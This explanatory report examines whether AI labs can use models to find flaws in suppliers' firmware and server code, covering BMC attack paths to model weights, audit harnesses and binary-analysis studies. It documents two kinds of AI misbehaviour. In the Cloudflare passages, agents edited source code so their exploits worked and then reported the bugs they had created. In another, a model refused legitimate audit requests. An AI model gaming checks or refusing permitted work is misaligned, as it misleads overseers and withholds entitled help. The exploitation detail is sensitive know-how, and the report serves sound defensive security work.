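# Can AI labs find flaws in their suppliers' firmware and infrastructure code before attackers do?

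## The code an AI lab depends on and did not write

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable AI models. A lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The lab wrote only a small part of the code on the servers that train and run its models. The rest comes from chip makers, server makers, cloud companies and open-source projects. Much of it arrives as closed binaries, which are programs supplied as machine code without the source code that programmers write and read.

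Any of this code may contain flaws that let an attacker in. A 2024 study by the research institute RAND counted 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, so a lab could use its own models to search its suppliers' code and try to get the flaws repaired before an attacker uses them. How well this can work depends first on what code there is, who can read it and who can change it.

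### One server, layer by layer

The DGX B200 is a server that NVIDIA sells for training and running large models. It holds eight Blackwell-generation GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). The lab's own training code runs as the top layer on such a machine, and almost everything beneath it is a dependency, meaning code or hardware that the lab relies on but somebody else makes.

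| Layer | Who writes it | Source code | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and serving code | The lab | The lab has it | The lab |
| Open-source packages | Volunteers and companies | Public | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Operating system, usually Linux | The Linux developers and a distributor | Public | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual ones | The Linux developers, software firms or cloud companies | Public for Linux's own, otherwise mostly closed | Whoever runs the physical machine, or its supplier |
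| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Partly public | The lab for the public part, NVIDIA for the rest |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Closed | NVIDIA |
| Network card firmware | The card's maker | Mostly closed | The card's maker |
| Processor security modules | AMD or Intel | Mostly closed | The processor's maker, often through the server's maker |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A firmware company, the server's maker or the OpenBMC project | Closed or partly public | Usually the server's maker |

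The upper layers are easy to inspect and fix. In Cisco's setup guide for another GPU server, the operating system is Ubuntu, a version of Linux. NVIDIA's parts list for one of its AI racks includes open-source programs such as Prometheus, which collects measurements from the machines. A lab can read and correct code like this, then run the corrected copy the same day without asking anyone.

The GPU driver, which lets the operating system use the GPU, is only partly open. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules, which run inside the core of the operating system, and GPUs from Blackwell onward work only with that published version. Outsiders can submit patches to the modules, but NVIDIA decides which ones enter an official release. CUDA, the software that training programs call to use the GPU, stayed closed when NVIDIA opened the modules in 2022. A third part of the driver runs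 on a small processor in the GPU that starts up and manages the chip. NVIDIA ships that part only as binary files, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

Nearly everything below the driver is firmware, which is software stored on a device that runs the device beneath the operating system. The July 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists separate version numbers for the GPUs, the switches that connect them, the BMC, the BIOS (the program that starts the processor and loads the operating system) and a chip that stores cryptographic keys. It also covers power supplies, drives, network adapters and connecting chips from at least eight other companies, including Broadcom, Intel, Samsung and Micron. NVIDIA bundles the updates and the operator installs them. Installation can be laborious because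 some updates take effect only after the operator disconnects and reconnects every power supply, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*.

More than one company can also be responsible for a single layer. AMD's server processors include SEV-SNP, a feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) covers flaws in SEV-SNP and in the unit that limits which memory an attached device can reach. The flaws are AMD's, but they affect the BIOS in four generations of Supermicro servers, so both companies have to act before an operator has a fix to install. A lab that rents its servers also depends on a third company, the cloud provider, which usually runs the hypervisor and installs the firmware. The provider's customers may have no access to either.

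### What an attacker gains from the BMC

The BMC is the best example of why the lower layers matter for model weights. It is a small, separate computer on the server board that lets administrators manage the server remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), prepared for the Black Hat security conference, describes it as having its own processor, memory, storage, user accounts and usually its own copy of Linux. It starts before the server and runs until the mains power is cut, even if the server is shut down. It connects to the network through its own port or the server's.

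BMCs help administrators run thousands of machines in a distant building. Anyone who logs in to a server's BMC, including an attacker, can use the server's keyboard and screen, switch its power on or off, update its firmware and choose what it boots from. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers could use a BMC to disable the server's security features, alter data on attached drives and spread malicious code across the network.

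NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers took over a BMC and used it to get into the server it manages. They used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's startup settings, which let them open a command line on the main operating system without any user's password. The test server's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, a check that lets only approved software start the machine, was off. But the researchers also confirmed that they could write from the BMC directly to the chip that holds the server's startup settings, and switch Secure Boot off that way.

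The researchers wanted control of a server, not a model, so the last step, from the server to the model's weights, is an inference, though a short one. A server that runs a model has to load the weights, and anyone who controls its operating system can usually read what it loads. Some BMCs offer a more direct path. Moore cites work from 2019 in which researchers used an HPE management controller to read encryption keys from a locked server's memory, without a helper program running on the server. This is harder on other controllers, and a server's settings can block it.

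Such an intrusion is also hard to notice and hard to undo. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that security software normally runs on the main operating system, above the BMC, and can see little of what happens beneath it. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the server's disk but not the BMC's storage. Even a firmware update may not help. Moore describes iLOBleed, a malicious program found on HPE controllers in 2021, which faked the installation of firmware updates and stayed in place.

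An attacker still has to reach the BMC first, either over the network or from a server they already control. This happens in practice. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of flaws used in attacks for the first time, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable state attackers, calls firmware protection essential because firmware implements all the other security mechanisms. An attacker who can modify an AI chip's firmware can switch off the features that keep the rest of the server from reading the chip's memory. On Blackwell GPUs, those features depend in part on the main processor's own protected area, the kind SEV-SNP provides, so a flaw in the processor's security module can also weaken the GPU's defences.

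### The terms for flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in code or hardware that lets someone do what the designer meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Not every vulnerability has an exploit. For example, NVIDIA's team found 18 vulnerabilities in the BMC firmware it studied and developed nine exploits. A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability.

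A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet issued a fix, usually because the vendor does not know about it. An N-day is a public vulnerability that the vendor has fixed but that remains on machines whose operators have not installed the fix. Both threaten model weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a digest of the RAND study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, shows that RAND's list of attacks has separate entries for them. Auditing a supplier's code mainly helps a lab find zero-days. To defend against N-days, a lab mostly needs to install updates faster.

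A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a shared public catalogue, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. It consists of a year and a serial number. The BMC flaw that CISA listed in 2025, for example, is CVE-2024-54085.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. HD Moore did this in August 2026 with flaws found in an AI-assisted audit of BMC firmware, withholding details until the manufacturers had dealt with them, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

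### Own code, open code and closed code

For auditing, the layers fall into three classes. A lab's own code is what it wrote itself and can read and change in full. Other people wrote the open code, such as Linux or the published part of NVIDIA's driver, but the lab can read it, fix it and run the fixed version. Closed code, such as GPU firmware, is code the lab can neither read directly nor fix.

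Researchers can still read a closed binary by decompiling it, that is, reconstructing approximate source code from the machine code. Fixing it is harder. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so that an attacker cannot install a doctored version. That rule would also stop a lab from installing its own repaired version, however well it understands the flaw. The signature proves only where the firmware came from, so signed firmware can still have many vulnerabilities.

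OpenBMC does not fit neatly into any class. It is an open-source version of BMC software backed by IBM, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, and NVIDIA uses it on its high-end AI servers (Larabel, 2024, *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train*). More than 15 modified versions are in active use, most of them held by chip makers and hardware partners, and a single NVIDIA GB200 rack runs about 60 different OpenBMC implementations, according to AMI's *Inside the Inaugural OpenBMC Meetup* (2026). Meta installs the project's latest code on its machines every week, so for Meta OpenBMC is fully open code. A lab that buys servers with the vendor's version already installed can study the public source, but that source may differ from what its machines run, and the lab will usually have to wait for the vendor to release a fix. For such a lab, OpenBMC is closer to open code when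 it comes to finding flaws and closer to closed code when it comes to fixing them.

### The case for auditing, in five premises

Suppose a lab wants to use its models to find flaws in its suppliers' code and so make its weights safer. For that to work in the straightforward way, with the flaw gone before anyone uses it, five things have to be true:

1. The lab can reach the code, as source or at least as a binary.
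2. Its models find real flaws in the code. Google's Big Sleep and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview have done so in open code, but closed firmware is harder material.
3. The lab finds a flaw before attackers do.
4. The vendor fixes it.
5. The fix gets installed on the machines that hold the weights.

NVIDIA's BMC work is a useful precedent, though people did the searching. NVIDIA was in roughly the same position as an AI lab because its servers depended on BMC firmware from another company, American Megatrends (AMI), and its researchers had no source code. They worked from a firmware image taken from a device, found the 18 flaws and reported them to AMI, which patched them. The first, second and fourth premises therefore held in this case.

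The third premise is much harder to establish. Nobody can show that no attacker already knew about the new flaws, and the team confirmed that the firmware still had a password weakness that had been public since 2013. That weakness, CVE-2013-4786, also counts against the fourth premise. Moore notes that the standard BMCs follow requires the behaviour behind it, so a vendor cannot remove it and still comply. As for the fifth premise, AMI's firmware runs on servers from many companies, and the fixes had to pass through those companies to each operator. NVIDIA is also an unusually important customer, and a smaller company reporting the same flaws might have waited longer for an answer.

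The conclusion holds for a given flaw only if all five premises are true of that flaw. If a lab found a hundred flaws, vendors fixed ninety and the lab installed sixty of the fixes, it would have closed sixty ways in, minus any that attackers had already used. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the weights are.

The audit can still be useful if some of the premises fail. It gives the lab nothing to act on if the lab cannot access the code or its models find no real flaws. But if the vendor never issues a fix, or the fix never reaches the machines, the lab still knows about the flaw and can cut a vulnerable BMC off from the rest of its network, watch for attempts to exploit the flaw, or buy different hardware next time. These measures don't remove the flaw, but they can make it much harder to exploit, and the lab can take most of them without the vendor's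 help.

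## How a model audits code when it has the source

A lab can most easily audit its own code and the open-source code that runs on its servers. Most of the public evidence that AI models can find real flaws comes from code like this. The model works inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results.

### The audit loop

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple harness that Anthropic used to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The audit then goes like this:

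1. The model rates the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Each file goes to a separate agent, a copy of the model that works on its own with tools, starting with the highest-rated files. Spreading the agents out makes them less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times.
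3. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis. If the program behaves correctly, the agent can revise its guess, add debugging code and try again.
5. It either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw, with an input or a short program that triggers it and steps for reproducing it.
6. A second agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to pursue.

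A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows what a good hypothesis looks like. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means that no slice owns the part yet. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. Because the count starts at zero, the last slice is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside the memory it set aside. Human reviewers had missed the flaw since 2010, as had fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

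Models audit code much better when the work is split into small jobs. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a single agent session can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository before the model runs out of room for what it has read. Cloudflare got better results by asking narrow questions, such as whether an attacker could inject commands into one particular function, and it ran about fifty agents at once. It also got better answers by asking separately whether the code was faulty and whether an outside attacker could reach the fault.

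### Confirming a flaw

Many of the most serious flaws in operating systems and browsers are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. C and C++ programs are prone to them because those languages give the programmer direct control of memory.

A tool called AddressSanitizer makes memory errors easy to confirm. A programmer turns it on when compiling the source code into machine code, and it adds checks that stop the program with an error message if it accesses the wrong memory. The agent then only has to supply an input and see whether the program crashes. A tool that automatically detects crashes this way is called a crash oracle. Anthropic used one with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs, all of which turned out to be real.

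A crash proves that the error exists, but not that an attacker can use it. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that an agent will edit the source code so that its exploit works, then report the bug it created. Cloudflare therefore runs every proof against the original code. Other agents write tests that prove something trivial, such as that a function for executing commands executes commands. Before an agent can file a report, it must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw lets them cross.

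Logic errors have no crash oracle, because the program does something its designers did not intend without breaking. A login page that lets someone in without a password still runs normally, so recognising the flaw requires knowing what the page is for. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could often work out the intended behaviour from the code. It found several ways to bypass logins completely, and a flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker get around certificate checks. But the researchers could not confirm its reports of logic errors as reliably as its reports of memory errors, which they could confirm almost perfectly.

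Agents can assess a suspected logic error, but a person usually has to confirm it. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a harness built by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to look for missing permission checks and for places where untrusted input reaches a sensitive command. Several agents assess each hypothesis, and another agent combines their verdicts. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every finding the agents confirm, and discard those they can't. The harness found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during one investigation, so the search for logic errors can work at scale, though each finding takes some expert time.

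### From Project Naptime to daily scans

Google's Big Sleep has the longest public record of any of these systems. It began as Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced in June 2024. Both work at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. They gave a model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and a tool for reporting results, and they compiled the target program with AddressSanitizer. They also had the model make many independent attempts, because it was bad at exploring several hypotheses in a single long attempt.

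The tools made a large difference. In one set of tests from Meta, a model had to exploit a memory error in a small made-up program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1, but with Naptime it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. On a harder set, its best score was 0.76, which fell to 0.55 after the researchers removed an easy solution the test's designers had accidentally left in. Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers in their daily work.

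Google DeepMind then joined the project, which became Big Sleep. In October 2024, the Big Sleep agent found its first flaw in real software, the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. This method, called variant analysis, gives a model a concrete place to start. The agent's first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked an extension, so it rewrote the test to use a different feature, and SQLite crashed.

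SQLite uses −1 to stand for a row's identifier, but one function treated it as an ordinary column position and would write just before the start of an array. A single line of SQL could trigger the flaw. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective.

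Google's *A summer of security*, from July 2025, covers Big Sleep's work on another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. In August Google announced 20 more flaws in open-source projects, including an image converter, printer software, a JavaScript engine and the Redis database (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*). According to Mezha's *Google's AI bug-detection tool finds 20 vulnerabilities in popular open source software*, Big Sleep found and reproduced all of them without human help, although a person checked the results at the end.

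Since April 2026, Big Sleep has automatically reviewed new code once a day in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared it with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made specifically for JavaScript engines. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 distinct vulnerabilities for which developers wrote a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. Big Sleep filed 441 reports in all, but many concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Within two years, Big Sleep had slightly outperformed the kind of specialised fuzzer that its team had expected to do at least as well. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) adds that Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of the company's AI tools, check changes across Chrome every 24 hours, and that in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release.

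It is less clear whether Big Sleep has found flaws in closed products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Apple credited it with five flaws in WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser. Safari is a closed product, but WebKit's source is public. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of the team's reports to vendors, includes 2026 entries for flaws in closed products such as Microsoft's Windows, Apple's image-processing software and AMD's Radeon graphics line. The list gives the product and the dates for each report, but not the person or tool that found the flaw. Big Sleep may have found some of these flaws, but its confirmed finds are in open code.

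### What a large audit finds

In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. To trigger it, one number had to be both below one limit and above another. That was possible only because the numbers wrap around, like a car's odometer, so an attacker could choose one so far out of range that it passed both checks.

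The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The cost of finding the flaw is closer to the $20,000 cost of the whole search. That is still a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, so cost is unlikely to stop a lab from auditing its open-source dependencies.

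Mythos Preview could turn some of the flaws it found into working exploits. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing service, then wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of the server. Nobody helped it after the first request. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed this flaw after reading the source, because compilers commonly add a protection that stops such attacks. The protection didn't cover the flawed function, which the researchers noticed only because the model tried to build the exploit.

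Other attempts to build exploits failed. The model found a memory error in a hypervisor that Carlini and colleagues left unnamed because its developers had not yet fixed the error. A malicious virtual machine could use the error to write to the memory of the host program that runs it. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model could not produce a working exploit that did more. This matters to a lab that rents cloud servers, because a full exploit could let another customer on the same machine break out of their virtual machine.

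The model also failed to exploit the memory errors it found in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to take full control in nearly a dozen cases. Its failure to exploit a single flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is harmless.

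Anthropic also asked outside experts to check 198 of the model's vulnerability reports by hand. The experts gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the reports, and a rating within one level of the model's in 98%. These percentages measure agreement on severity, not the share of the model's raw suspicions that were real. The sample was selective, since Anthropic triages its findings first and sends the most severe ones to the experts. The result suggests that a lab can use the model's ratings to decide which reports to read first.

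### How many findings are worth acting on

OpenAI has published figures from an audit of its own systems, which is the most favourable case for a lab. In 2026 it mobilised more than 250 people to look for flaws in over 100 service areas. The work grew into what it calls the Defense Factory, a continuous process in which agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, reproduce the flaws, find the team responsible and write a patch. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives five rates, each of which measures something different:

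| Rate | Share of what | What happened to that share |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Findings | OpenAI identified them as duplicates |
| 19.5% | Findings | Agents reproduced the flaw in running software |
| 0.81% | Apparently, findings that had passed the test in running software | They were false alarms |
| 90.6% | Findings routed to a team | The team accepted responsibility |
| 0.53% | Fixes | OpenAI had to undo them |

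The 0.81% is the error rate after dynamic validation, in which agents try to trigger each suspected flaw in a running copy of the service, not the error rate of the model's first guesses. If both percentages are calculated as they appear to be, a thousand findings would yield 195 reproduced flaws, of which one or two would be false alarms. Some of the other 805 would be duplicates, and others could be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger because the test copy lacked a component or had the wrong settings. OpenAI had to fix many such problems before it could tell whether a test had failed to trigger a flaw or had never run properly. It does not give the total number of findings, so the rates don't show how many flaws it removed.

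Cloudflare does give totals, which show a similar amount of sorting. By June 2026 its discovery harness had produced 20,799 candidate flaws, of which about 12,057 passed a first round of checks. Findings from a second harness brought the pool to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates, or 39%, which is close to OpenAI's share. It set aside another 1,154 because they were in the wrong repository or posed little risk, leaving 7,245 for its engineers to act on. If a lab sent its raw findings to a supplier, the supplier would have to do this sorting.

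Fixing flaws can be difficult even when one company writes the software, finds the flaws and controls the machines, as OpenAI did in its audit. OpenAI's agents wrote all the patches, and people reviewed them. When an engineer merges a patch, it becomes part of the shared source code, but the machines keep running the old program until somebody deploys the new one. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some merged fixes were not running across its machines. It did not say how large the gap was, but it responded by testing more of its fixes after deployment. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else that the code depended on.

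### What one audit misses

None of these figures shows how many flaws the models missed. Cloudflare does not estimate that number, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large codebase. It has found that repeated runs of its original audit instructions keep turning up more flaws. A single run catches only about half of the flaws that several runs catch, and it tends to catch the simpler ones.

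When Cloudflare ran different models on the same code, each found a different share of the flaws. It now uses one model to search and another to judge the findings, partly so that the second doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. A lab that relies on its own models may miss flaws that a competitor's model would find, even if its own are the best available.

Groß found the same pattern when he compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli. Only 25% of the specific bugs the two tools reported in V8 overlapped. That figure probably understates how much they have in common, so he also tested whether each could find vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated the overlap at about 60%. By either measure, many flaws could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends that vendors use both. According to Google's Chrome team, fuzzers remain especially good at finding bugs that depend on interactions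 between distant parts of a program.

Models also sometimes refuse to do the work. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of publicly available models, but it still refused some legitimate requests. It once refused to examine a project, then agreed after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory errors but declined to write an exploit to demonstrate them. Code that a model refused to examine can look the same as code in which it found no flaws, unless the harness records refusals.

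### What the lab loses with closed code

A lab auditing its own or open-source code can read the source, run the program and fix it. With closed code, the lab can't read the source or fix the program, and running it is much harder.

Without the source, a lab usually can't recompile the program with AddressSanitizer, its best way to confirm memory errors. It also lacks the record of past changes, which Big Sleep used as its starting point in SQLite. A model can still decompile a closed binary, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in smartphone firmware this way. But the model has to keep checking its reconstructed code against the original binary.

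A test environment takes effort to build even for familiar software. Cloudflare's agents can request tools and systems they lack, and they made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories. To confirm its finding, one agent needed a FreeBSD virtual machine, which is easy enough to provide. But firmware for a network card or a BMC is written for specific hardware, so the lab needs either the device itself or an emulator accurate enough for the firmware to start.

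The ability to fix flaws is the hardest of the three to replace. A lab that finds a flaw in its GPUs' firmware can report it and suggest a patch, but it still has to wait for NVIDIA to release a fix.

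## Auditing closed firmware without the vendor's help

After Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw in 2024, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, called the result impressive. But in IT Brew's *Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero day*, he argued that the method needs a program's full source code, so it can't work on closed products such as Windows or Adobe Reader. If he was right, a lab couldn't use its models on most of the firmware in its servers.

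In April 2026, Anthropic reported a way to look for vulnerabilities without the source code. Carlini and colleagues started with stripped binaries, which lack the function and variable names that help people follow code. Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the binary. The researchers then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to find vulnerabilities, checking against the binary where appropriate. This check matters because the reconstruction is partly guesswork and may contain flaws that the real program doesn't have. The researchers used the same harness as for open code and ran the agent over each program several times.

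Carlini and colleagues report that this worked on closed browsers and operating systems. The model found ways to crash servers remotely, flaws in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone, and chains of flaws that let an ordinary user take over a desktop computer. The smartphone result is closest to a lab's problem, because phone firmware is also closed code written for particular hardware.

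No vendor had published a fix for any of these flaws when the post came out, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of two reports instead. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document, so once Anthropic releases the reports, readers can confirm that it hasn't changed them since April. The post still shows only the hashes. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities the company had reported, all in open-source projects. Outsiders therefore can't yet check Anthropic's results on closed software.

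Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) also argues that readers can't tell whether Anthropic's examples are typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. It adds that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and that specialised firmware does not resemble that data. Anthropic has since partly answered the first point for open code, where outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The dashboard has no such figure for closed binaries, so the best measurements for those come from other researchers.

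### Detection and false-alarm rates

In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an agent called SLYP and tested it on Windows, one of Childs's examples. SLYP gives a model a decompiler, tools for following which function calls which, and a debugger attached to a running copy of Windows. The targets were 20 components of Windows services that accept requests from ordinary programs but mostly run with higher privileges.

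Lee and colleagues looked for one type of flaw, in which two requests arrive at almost the same moment and one releases memory that the other is still using. Requests could enter the components through 379 functions, 64 of which were vulnerable. For comparison, the researchers also ran two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with only basic decompiling tools.

| Agent and model | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed with a crash, of 40 |
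|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP with GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| SLYP with Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |

A conventional analysis program made for this type of flaw found at most 35 of the 64 vulnerable functions, with many false alarms. The general agents found most of the flaws but confirmed none, because they had no way to run tests against Windows. With SLYP's tools, they confirmed about as many as SLYP did. The choice of model mattered more for confirming flaws than for finding them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, found 42 of the 64 functions with SLYP but confirmed only 5 of the 40 cases.

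SLYP's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the list of 64 flaws includes only those that the three agents found or other researchers had already reported. Nobody knows how many flaws all three agents missed. Lee and colleagues also ran each agent three times on every component and counted only its best run. But SLYP's practical results are strong enough that Childs's objection no longer holds, at least for Windows. SLYP found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, including eight in drivers that run in the core of the system. Microsoft has paid $203,000 in rewards for them, and 23 have CVE numbers.

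Windows is easier to audit than most firmware, though, because Microsoft publishes the names of many functions in its binaries and Windows runs in an ordinary virtual machine. In *Veritas*, Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) removed the first advantage. They took 20 known flaws from ten open-source projects, compiled the programs and stripped out the function names. All 20 flaws were out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory.

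The Veritas system works in three steps. A conventional program traces how outside data could reach a risky memory operation. A model then follows each route, one function at a time, and assesses whether the operation could go out of bounds. Finally, a group of agents runs the audited program in a debugger to check whether the operation does go out of bounds.

Veritas found 18 of the 20 flaws. Claude Code found seven and Codex five, although both had the source code. When Claude Code worked from the binary with the same analysis tools as Veritas, it found five. In this test, the harness mattered more than access to the source code.

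One of the flaws, in a library for reading data files, shows why. The library set aside memory for a list and then filled it in a loop. Claude Code read the source and concluded that the size of the memory and the length of the loop would always match because they came from the same number. But the program multiplied that number by eight to get the memory size. If the number was large enough, the result exceeded the largest value the computer could store and wrapped around to a small one. Veritas tracked the multiplication and caught the flaw.

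Zheng and colleagues checked all 623 candidates that Veritas produced for seven program versions, and no false alarms remained after the final step. Claude Code, which had the source code, produced 186 false alarms on the same programs. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude Code, because the researchers counted any report that didn't match a known flaw as false, and some of the 186 may have been real. The test was also easier for every tool that worked from binaries than auditing shipped firmware would be, because the programs were compiled without optimisation, which keeps machine code close to the source. Vendors usually optimise what they ship.

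Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse at finding something hidden on purpose. In *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the software company Quesma hid backdoors, or secret ways in, in programs of about 40 megabytes and gave 26 models free decompiling tools. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second at detecting the backdoors but succeeded only 49% of the time, and Quesma reports that it often flagged safe software as dangerous. The same model found all 64 vulnerable functions with SLYP, but SLYP told it which functions to examine and what type of flaw to look for. A backdoor can be anywhere and can look like ordinary code. Labs should therefore expect an audit to be less reliable at finding something a supplier planted in its firmware than at finding the supplier's mistakes.

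### Getting and unpacking the image

None of these tests used server firmware. The fullest public account of a model-assisted audit of such firmware comes from HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero and presented his results in August 2026. Over about a month, he searched the firmware of BMCs and similar management devices with help from several AI models. According to Moore, they repeatedly unpacked an image, decompiled it, looked for suspicious code, tried to disprove each suspicion, and tested the remaining ones in an emulator and then on real hardware.

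An audit starts with a copy of the firmware. Many vendors let customers download updates, which usually contain the complete program. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, has collected 80,000 images of UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS, from every major vendor over a span of more than ten years. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. If a vendor doesn't publish its images, a lab with the legal right to do so can often copy the firmware from a chip in one of its own servers.

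The next step is to unpack the BMC firmware, which is often a small, compressed Linux system. This gives the researcher its individual programs, settings and sometimes passwords. Moore used standard tools, without secret keys from the vendors, and extracted 168 full file systems, including at least one from 33 of the 40 vendors.

Some images contain no Linux file system. The firmware in power equipment from APC and Eaton, for example, is a single program for a small chip. HPE's iLO, the management controller in its servers, also comes as one large signed program. Moore could still read these images directly, because a signature doesn't hide the code.

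Encryption can be a barrier to auditing. Huawei encrypts the firmware of its older BMCs and keeps the key in a security chip on the device, and Moore found no way to read those images from the download alone. But encryption protects firmware only if the key is protected too. In one Supermicro image, four layers of encryption and packaging protected the settings file, but the same image contained every key needed to open them. An earlier team also got past the encryption of HPE's iLO 5 firmware, as runZero described at the time.

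### Decompiling the code

A decompiler can't recover information that the compiler discarded. In one of the Windows services that Lee and colleagues studied, the source code would have had a named field for a print job's data. The decompiled version shows only a value stored 80 bytes into an unnamed object. A person or model has to work out what the value is for and which other functions use it. *VulDec* (2026) found that older automatic vulnerability detectors made for source code also tend to perform worse or fail on decompiled code because of this missing information.

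 Its proposed remedy is to have a language model do the decompiling, so that the result looks more like code a person would write.

Decompilers can also misread firmware that runs an unusual operating system. HPE's iLO 4 runs INTEGRITY, a system for embedded devices, and the decompiler Ghidra misread its layout. Ghidra produced about 672 functions that didn't exist and found no links between the code and the text messages it uses. Moore had to rebuild the program's memory map from another table in the file. Even then, 14 of 24 decompiling runs ran out of memory and still reported success. A model working from such output could miss flaws in the code that was left out.

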